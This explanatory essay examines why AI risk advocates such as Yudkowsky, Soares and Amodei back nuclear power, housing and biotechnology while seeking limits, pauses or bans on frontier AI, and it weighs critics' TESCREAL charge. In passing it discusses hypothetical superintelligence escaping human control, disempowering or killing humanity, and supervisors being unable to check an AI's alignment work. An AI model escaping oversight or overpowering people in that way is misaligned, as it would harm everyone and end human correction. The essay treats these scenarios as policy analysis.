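# Pro-technology AI risk advocates: support for nuclear power, housing, biotechnology and growth alongside limits on frontier AI

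## What the critics charge and what the advocates say

AI risk advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and they want limits or safeguards on it. They are concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Many of them favor looser rules in other areas. They think that governments regulate nuclear reactors too heavily, that planning rules stop cities from building enough apartments, and that new medicines take too long to reach patients.

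Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, favour nuclear power. The California politician Scott Wiener has written laws to speed up housing construction and one that puts new duties on AI developers. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in 2023, called himself a "doomer" (a nickname for people who expect an AI catastrophe) who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build a human level" AI. E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is a movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Someone asked online whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, replied that the word for that was "doomer".

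Both remarks appear in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, a former insider who is now a critic. Torres reads them as an admission that doomers are accelerationists about everything except AI, and argues that the two camps therefore share most of their views.

### The movements

Accelerationists think that AI poses little danger and that delaying it would do a lot of harm. Guillaume Verdon, who started e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at zero or close to it. He also believes that life and civilization exist to use up energy, and that a civilization should therefore keep increasing the amount it uses. Supporting e/acc doesn't require accepting this theory. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, in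 The New Atlantis, e/acc's founders worry that the tech world is captive to a monoculture and that fear of the future could paralyse it. Most accelerationists oppose government regulation of AI.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It formed around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, later took up animal welfare and the long-term future, and became a major source of money for AI safety. Critics focus most on longtermism, the view that how our actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics, though many effective altruists give to malaria charities and have no strong opinion about the far future.

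Progress studies is a movement that studies the causes of scientific and economic progress in order to speed it up. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named it in 2019. The abundance movement focuses more on legislation and wants to remove rules that block housing, energy, infrastructure and science. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* (2025) made the word popular. The movement overlaps with the older YIMBY movement ("yes in my back yard"), which campaigns for cities to permit more housing. Members of progress studies disagree among themselves about superintelligence, as do members of the abundance movement. All three movements share some degree of techno-optimism with the accelerationists. Techno-optimism is the view that new technology has been, and will mostly be, good for people and that society should usually build it faster.

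### The limits that advocates ask for

The demands of AI risk advocates range from reporting requirements to bans. Many of the milder ones come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, is enthusiastic about technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. On 30 November 2026 he then proposed principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when their own staff begin using it, and when they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A government agency or government-approved outside auditor would test the models. If it found an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities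 could block a model's release or further training.

Pacing goes further than audits because it slows the work even when nobody has found a problem. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The wait is meant to hold back recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself and has moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first long stage of training) from November to January. In a separate essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before a system crosses each successive threshold (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

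A pause would stop development until some condition is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the technology's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, though it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it in January.

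The same bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence with no end date, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first criterion could cover models well short of the superintelligence that most advocates fear. Lawmakers in Britain are also pursuing a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

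Advocates at different points on this range think little of each other's proposals. Casar answered Amodei's essay by repeating that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its competitors "woefully inadequate". Someone who asks for audits and someone who asks for prison sentences may share a fear and little else, so it is equally risky to attribute to all of them a single ideology or a single carefully reasoned exception to their support for technology.

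### Two readings of the same pattern

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism (using technology to turn humans into something beyond human), extropianism (an early libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform history), cosmism (spreading through the universe and re-engineering it), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. The shared-ideology charge is that AI risk advocates and accelerationists both hold this ideology and differ only on tactics. On this account, both camps want superintelligence to bring about a posthuman civilization that spreads across the stars, but the accelerationists want superintelligence immediately, while the advocates want it once they can make it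 share their values. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres calls the two worldviews "identical twins" apart from this difference. Support for reactors and growth counts as further evidence for the charge, because a civilization with such ambitions needs enormous amounts of energy and wealth. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes the same connection in the work of the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, whose vision of a good future, according to the article, depends on faster growth and on AI that multiplies it.

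The rival reading is that these advocates make a targeted exception, setting aside a general presumption in favor of technology only where a stated condition is met. That condition is usually unrecoverable loss, a harm that leaves nobody alive or able to correct the mistake. After a reactor accident, engineers investigate and change the design. A city can repair or demolish a bad apartment block, and a regulator can withdraw a drug. If a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, there would be no second attempt. This reasoning requires believing that most technology does more good than harm and that superintelligence might cause such a loss, but it doesn't require any opinion about posthumans or distant galaxies. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen share several unusual assumptions, such as that intelligences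 descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is over facts.

Torres writes in Truthdig that longtermists tend to treat AI as "an exception to the rule against state intervention", and the advocates describe their own position in nearly the same way. Both sides therefore accept that the exception exists but disagree about what produces it. Finding another advocate who supports nuclear power would not resolve that disagreement.

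Torres has also narrowed the charge. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, wanting to create a posthuman species is a necessary condition for membership, and Torres would leave out some effective altruists. This makes the charge easier to check. The Truthdig article relies heavily on quotations from MacAskill, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. With this condition, those quotations are good evidence about the three authors but much weaker evidence about a state legislator or a housing campaigner who has come to worry about AI.

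### Four tests

If advocates restrict AI because a mistake with it might be final, they should also restrict other technologies with that property, and engineered pathogens are the obvious candidate. Finding that they do would fit the targeted exception, but it would also fit the shared-ideology charge, since anyone who longs for a posthuman future has reason to fear whatever might prevent it. Brennan notes that most of the people under attack worry about engineered pandemics as well as AI. It would be more informative to find that the rule applied only to AI, because it would then look like a justification added afterwards, and the targeted exception would lose most of its appeal.

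The readings differ on how common it should be for people without transhumanist beliefs to support both technological growth and limits on frontier AI. If the limits are a targeted exception, there should be many such people, because the argument from unrecoverable loss works for anyone who wants their children to live. If the shared-ideology charge is right, they should be rare, or should turn out to have taken this combination of views from institutions and donors with transhumanist beliefs. The second possibility matters because Torres's acronym is partly a claim about intellectual history, and ideas can spread far beyond the people who first held them. But tracing where someone got an idea doesn't show that they share the ideology behind it.

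It is hard to find out what people believe. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many do not call themselves one because the view is so common there. A commenter on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* guessed that the figure was closer to 5 to 10 per cent of adults. Neither estimate comes from a survey. If silence is treated as a sign of belief, no evidence could answer the question, so it is fairer to judge people by what they have said, written or funded.

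Many potential allies of the AI risk advocates dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs, electricity bills or the power of a few companies, and they are often better organized than the advocates. Sanders wants superintelligence banned, and he has also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. An advocate with a narrow target should welcome the ban but hesitate over the moratorium, which would also hold up computing for uses that pose no risk of extinction. Both readings imply that advocates will mostly keep to their narrow target even when such allies are available, because neither a techno-utopian nor a cautious techno-optimist wants to block data centers in general. Keeping to the target is evidence against the accelerationists' accusation that advocates are "decels" who want to slow everything down. Drifting from it would count against both readings, although a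 campaigner may join a coalition for its votes without adopting its opinions.

Advocates can also be judged on whether they say what would make them accept the AI they now oppose. Altman and Brockman's ceiling would rise as safeguards improved. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once the new department had its rules in place, but they set no such condition for lifting their ban on superintelligence. Amodei has instead given a condition for stopping. He thinks that companies can build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

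Torres says that Yudkowsky would build superintelligence as soon as possible once he knew how to align it with human values, and treats this as proof of the shared ideology. Here too, both readings predict that advocates would state a condition for building it, so only the content of the condition helps to choose between them. If it requires only that an AI carry the advocates' values into space, that favours Torres. If it requires that living people be able to survive a mistake and correct it, that favours the targeted exception. A condition that no developer could ever satisfy fits neither reading, and suggests an opposition to AI that does not depend on the risk.

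## Yudkowsky and Soares: for nuclear power and cryonics, against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares are an extreme example of people who are enthusiastic about technology but afraid of AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. They also think governments hold back most other technologies far too much.

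On the book's website, they answer the question *Are you anti-technology?* with a flat no. They publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them), human intelligence augmentation (making people smarter by technical means) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They think customers who understand and accept an invention's risks should be free to use it if it endangers no one else. They would even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders. They cite London, where burning coal during industrialization caused a lot of lung cancer, but they think the world was better off once industrialization was complete. They expect some of these views to be unpopular with their readers.

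They criticize more regulation in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another answer on the site. They believe that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying or preventing good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They blame zoning for part of the high price of housing, and say that onerous regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. To anyone worried that halting AI would slow the world down too much, they recommend speeding it up elsewhere, with more nuclear plants and more research into making people healthier, stronger and smarter. They call this "the sort of mad science that leaves behind survivors".

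### The argument from scope

Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for superintelligence because of its "scope". They distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, the lives of innocent bystanders, and the entire human species. They think this matters doubly when the field is immature and the odds are awful.

As the risks increase, the people exposed to them no longer consent, their number grows, and at the highest level nobody is left to recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares don't separate these three changes, but readers can use their coal example to do so.

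Yudkowsky and Soares applaud coal-fired industrialization, even though the Londoners who breathed the coal smoke had not agreed to it. They evidently think consent is enough to permit a dangerous technology, but not required. The complaint that AI companies are gambling with the lives of people they never asked may be a good one, but by the standard Yudkowsky and Soares apply to coal, it isn't enough to justify a ban.

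The number of people at risk does not settle the matter either. Coal smoke killed many people, and Yudkowsky and Soares name no death toll that would have changed their verdict. If only numbers counted, the ladder would let large enough benefits outweigh any number of deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, and someone who thinks superintelligence would cure aging could argue that it would save more lives than that.

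Coal and superintelligence clearly differ in whether humanity could recover from the harm. Industrial London had survivors, who enjoyed the new wealth and could later clean up the air. Extinction would leave nobody to recover or enjoy the benefits, and a species that keeps risking extinction will eventually go extinct. Yudkowsky distinguished extinction from other dangers long before the book. When a commenter on his *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) asked about other dangers, he replied that neither nuclear weapons nor robotic weapons had struck him as "probable total extinction events".

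This standard applies to humanity as a whole. The Londoner who died of lung cancer did not recover, and anyone who thinks that nobody may impose deadly risks on strangers will reject the verdict on coal. They could still support a ban on superintelligence solely because people have not consented to the risk. The standard also has the grim implication that a nuclear war with survivors is better than extinction, because humanity could recover from it. According to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI companies even by military action that risked killing billions of people in such a war.

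The probability of extinction matters too, because someone could imagine a path to it from almost any technology. The journal Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled how hard it is to make an AI's goals compatible with human interests (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes regulation, calls their case "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. A reader can accept the ranking of technologies by danger and still deny that AI belongs at the top.

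One can support a halt without sharing their near-certainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that society takes stringent precautions against far less likely and far less deadly accidents, including in the nuclear industry. The comparison is awkward for MIRI because Yudkowsky and Soares think nuclear regulation is too strict, but it still works if equally strict rules are appropriate for a technology that could kill everyone.

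### What they want to ban, and for how long

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" in *Resources for Chapter 13*. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they define artificial superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close developers can safely come to such a system, the treaty would also ban work that materially advances toward it.

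Scher and colleagues turned this into a detailed agreement to be led by the United States and China. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer could use up to 10²² operations without monitoring. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors would have to approve the training and could pause it. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model above 10²³. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. The agreement would therefore prohibit training another model on GPT-4's scale.

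The limits on hardware help enforce the limits on training. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might have about that many. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so the rules for smaller training runs would depend more on honest reporting, informants and inspections.

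The ban would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, on spreading training across many locations, and on general-purpose training methods that need much less computing power or bring models much closer to superintelligence. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend these restrictions by noting that a single 2017 paper described the algorithm that made today's language models practical. They argue that if another discovery allowed people to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need much more intrusive controls, and those controls would fail sooner.

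Consumers would notice little of this. They could keep using existing chatbots, and the agreement explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the ban narrow, but it would make some of the ordinary work of chip designers and university computer scientists illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo beneficial AI, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

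In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares insist on strict enforcement even against countries that don't accept the danger. The MIRI agreement starts with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It allows narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence only in an emergency or after other methods have failed, and the attacks must end when the dangerous work stops.

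Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt. They want it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Member states would review the agreement every three years. A state could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, though the others could use that time to ensure that the withdrawing state kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that some rogue actor would evade the controls. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. They also wouldn't want to hold humanity there, because they hope that its descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

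### Smarter humans as a way out

Since the halt can't last, humanity needs a way to use the time. The best plan Yudkowsky and Soares can think of is to use biotechnology to make some people considerably more intelligent and have them solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same trouble, and were repeatedly sure they were about to make gold. Such mistakes normally do limited harm, because experiments expose them and someone tries again. With superintelligence, the first failed experiment could kill everyone, so researchers need to know in advance whether their solution works. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to solve the problem for researchers, because an AI able to do so would already be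 clever enough to be dangerous, and its human supervisors couldn't check its answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter human would still have a human brain and human emotions, and that people come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI does not. Someone a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Einstein worked out general relativity from limited evidence, long before satellites could confirm its predictions about clocks. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which appeals for scientists and funders, they add that if smarter people made science and medicine advance very quickly, there would be less reason to rush toward superhuman AI. The research they list includes repeated embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces. They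 are unsure that any of it will work in practice and want humanity to pursue other non-AI routes as well.

The most obvious difficulty is how long augmentation would take. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* observes that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that augmentation could not win a race against AI companies, so they want the halt first. But rival governments would then have to maintain the halt for a generation or more, unless scientists found a way to enhance adults.

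Another critic, Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, considers a program that could raise IQs into the 300s and in effect create a successor species. He thinks aligning such people looks harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a more modest program, with slow increases in intelligence, visibly altruistic participants and well-designed institutions, and they concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. The risk therefore depends largely on how intelligent a person must be to solve alignment. The further beyond Einstein that person must be, the less safe it is to assume that they will still think and feel as other humans do.

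Defenders also make a more general argument. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) argues that making people less intelligent would probably not reduce existential risk. Since the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, he concludes that raising it would probably help. His first step is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might never build superintelligence. The argument is stronger if AI development stops first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

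Their support for augmentation again shows how little weight they put on consent, since a child cannot agree to the selection or editing of the embryo it grew from. If the procedure went wrong, some people would suffer, but others would still be around to stop it, much as with coal.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In November 1996 he announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity here is the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future impossible for us to predict. The announcement (Yudkowsky 1996, in *Sites*) also advertised a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence, so his interest in augmentation is older than his fear of AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed an institution for reaching the goal, and the Singularity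 Institute, which later became MIRI, followed in July 2000.

Yudkowsky's upbringing partly explains his support for technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read the science fiction author Jerry Pournelle's defense of technology against people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. He learned to distrust anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he thought such people usually wanted either applause or heavy regulation. In 2008 he still thought this distrust had some basis, and cited an estimate that slow FDA approval prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One commenter objected that the estimate leaves out the quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because the FDA exists.

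He also had a philosophical argument for building superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them, and that if life has none, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. He later realized he had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it.

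Yudkowsky's first doubts were about molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) rather than AI. During a debate about it in 1997 or 1998, he realized that intelligent life on Earth might not survive this technology. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that superintelligence would arrive first. Fear of extinction initially made him more of an accelerationist, because he still believed that a superintelligence would be good.

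Yudkowsky lost that belief in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 designs and seeing that, to the extent they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He realized that he could follow the rules of science, mean well and be the best candidate for the job, and still die. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he writes. He resolved not to go ahead until he knew positively that doing so was safe. He first applied this rule to his own project and later called for everyone else to stop.

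Most of this account comes from Yudkowsky's memory, and he distrusts his reconstruction of what he believed in 1997, but the 1996 announcement confirms his early enthusiasm. He also kept more of his technophilia than he suggests, since he went on supporting progress, complaining about the FDA and hoping for a future in space. But he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if people built it without knowing how to align it.

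### Why both sides claim the case

Critics can point to how much of Yudkowsky's early transhumanism survived. In a hostile profile, the New Statesman (2025) follows him from the transhumanist books of his youth to his essay "Coding a Transhuman AI". Truthdig's title presents the fear of AI as a cover for eugenics, and a plan to breed or engineer geniuses makes the accusation easy to understand. Torres's claim that the two camps differ only on tactics also fits Yudkowsky's life fairly well. He still wants the future among the stars that he wanted before 2002, and he supports the halt partly so that humanity survives to reach it.

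Defenders can point out that Yudkowsky abandoned the plan he had built his life around because he came to believe it would kill people, which is how someone making a targeted exception should behave. He and Soares also seem to mean what they say. Truthdig notes that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement contributions.

Yudkowsky and Soares would end the halt once researchers know how to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. They want researchers to know this before the first attempt because they expect no chance to correct a failure. This condition is about survival, which is consistent with the view that they are making a targeted exception for superintelligence. But they also want humanity to make the transition to smarter minds eventually, as Torres says.

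The argument for the ban does not depend on that hope. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would gladly work with people who dislike human augmentation, and that everyone can argue about whether to outlaw or subsidize it once the immediate danger has passed.

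## Nuclear power: does its history argue against restricting AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares blame onerous regulation for the decline of the American nuclear industry. If they are right, people who want to restrict AI may be about to repeat the mistake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this possibility in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He recalled that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and felt absolutely sure they were preventing disaster. But Aaronson argues that by adding bureaucracy and driving up the cost of reactors, they kept the world dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause today's climate crisis.

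Aaronson takes this history to show that well-meaning people can be certain about a technology and badly wrong, not that AI is safe. He allows that he could be wrong about reactors too. If it turned out that only global warming was holding off another ice age, the activists would have saved civilization. He therefore declines to endorse any detailed prediction about AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic. This limits the analogy's use as an argument against restricting AI, because someone who doubts every forecast has no more reason to trust the forecast that AI will be harmless than any other.

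### How safe and how expensive reactors are

The evidence supports Aaronson's view of reactor safety better than his view of the activists' influence. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. At that rate, supplying a town of 150,000 entirely with nuclear power would cause one death every 33 years on average. Wind and solar are about as safe as nuclear.

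The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, and in 2017 Our World in Data put the toll in the tens of thousands, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017). But even if Chernobyl had killed 90,000 people, nuclear power would have caused only about one death per terawatt-hour, a third of the rate for gas. The fossil fuel figures are probably too low, because they come from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have good pollution controls. Our World in Data suggests that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher, and that fossil-fuel electricity kills between 1.1 and 2.55 million people a year.

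Strict regulation may partly explain nuclear power's low death rate, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that the rules were too strict. But there was a lot of room to loosen them, because reactors could have been a hundred times as deadly without being deadlier than gas.

An average over past years is a poor guide to disasters that haven't happened yet. Hydropower has a death rate of 1.3 per terawatt-hour, almost entirely because the Banqiao Dam in China failed in 1975 and killed about 171,000 people. Without that accident the rate would be 0.04. Anyone who had judged dams by their record in 1974 would have missed most of the danger. The same caution applies to Aaronson's remark that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody, because most people who feared extinction were worried about later, more capable systems.

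American reactors did become much more expensive. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. The best evidence that regulation was responsible comes from plants that were already under construction when regulators imposed new safety requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that these plants cost 2.8 times as much as plants from before the accident and took 2.2 times as long to build.

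Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all the reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many places than in the United States, and in some they fell for a time. They conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and her colleagues of cherry-picking data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. IFP expected financing to nearly double the cost of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

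The claim that lighter regulation would have given the world cheap nuclear power is more speculative. Lang (2017) calculates that reactors might now cost about a tenth as much if the industry's early progress had continued, but this extends a trend from its first years across more than four decades. Supporters of nuclear power also disagree about whether regulation is to blame. In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the Breakthrough Institute complains that progressive supporters deny that regulation raised costs appreciably, while opponents say it did.

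The activists' share of the blame is even harder to establish. The rules that followed Three Mile Island were a response to a real accident, and cheaper competitors might have beaten nuclear power in some markets anyway. A commenter on Aaronson's post adds that many activists must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon, so they could hardly have known that their victory would prolong the use of coal. That makes them less to blame, but it also strengthens Aaronson's warning about unexpected consequences.

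### Alexander's reply: don't bet everything

Scott Alexander, a blogger well known in the rationalist community, agrees with Aaronson that restricting nuclear power did harm, but doesn't think the same lesson applies to AI. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says housing rules and ethics reviews of medical research have done similar damage. He thinks building reactors as fast as possible might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil fuel pollution. He reads Aaronson as arguing mainly against people who would ban AI for spreading misinformation. That reading is a little generous, since Aaronson says he also disagrees with the people who fear extinction.

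Alexander's main argument uses the Kelly rule, a formula from finance for how much of your money to stake on a favorable bet. Suppose you start with $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip at even money, so that you either double your stake or lose it. You are slightly psychic and guess right 75 per cent of the time. Each dollar you stake becomes $1.50 on average, which seems to be a reason to stake as much as you can. Five flips would turn out as follows:

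| Stake on each flip | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0% |
| Half your money | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0% |
| All your money | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

Betting everything gives the highest average because in 24 per cent of cases (0.75⁵) you win all five flips and end up with $32,000. In the other 76 per cent you lose everything and have nothing left to bet. After 50 flips, your chance of still having any money would be about one in 1.8 million.

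The Kelly rule looks for the stake that makes your money grow fastest over a long series of bets. If you stake a fraction *f* of your money and win with probability *p*, a win multiplies your money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many flips the logarithm of your money grows at an average rate of

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

per flip. This rate is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, which for a 75 per cent chance of winning is one half. Your money then typically grows by about 14 per cent a flip. If you regularly stake more than about 84 per cent, you will probably get poorer over time, even though every single flip is in your favor.

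Alexander thinks science and technology are great bets that sometimes lose. His examples of losses include leaded gasoline, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects. Society mostly recovered from these losses, and the bets as a whole left it better off. But he says that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%." This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from scope, but Alexander adds a reason for people who love technology to care about it. A civilization that keeps taking good bets will do very well, as long as it never takes one that could destroy it.

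### How much depends on the odds

To show the difference, Alexander imagines a world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going badly. In that world, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If the world instead tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, it has one chance in 1,024 of an unimaginably good future, and otherwise everyone dies.

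The 50 per cent is an assumption, and the result changes enormously with it. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, where *r* is the risk of extinction from each:

| Risk from each technology | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% |

Two of these rows match what Aaronson and Alexander have said about AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution". Alexander gives an estimate of 20 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). Neither estimate comes from a calculation that others could check.

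Humanity may also have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. At Alexander's 50 per cent, it would then have an even chance of survival, which is terrible but far better than one in 1,024. The figure for ten technologies is better read as an argument against a general policy of accepting such gambles whenever the potential benefit looks large enough. Even if each of the ten carried only a 1 per cent risk, that policy would have about a one in ten chance of killing everyone. No reactor accident comes close to killing everyone, so someone can reject Alexander's odds and still think AI needs much stricter rules than nuclear power.

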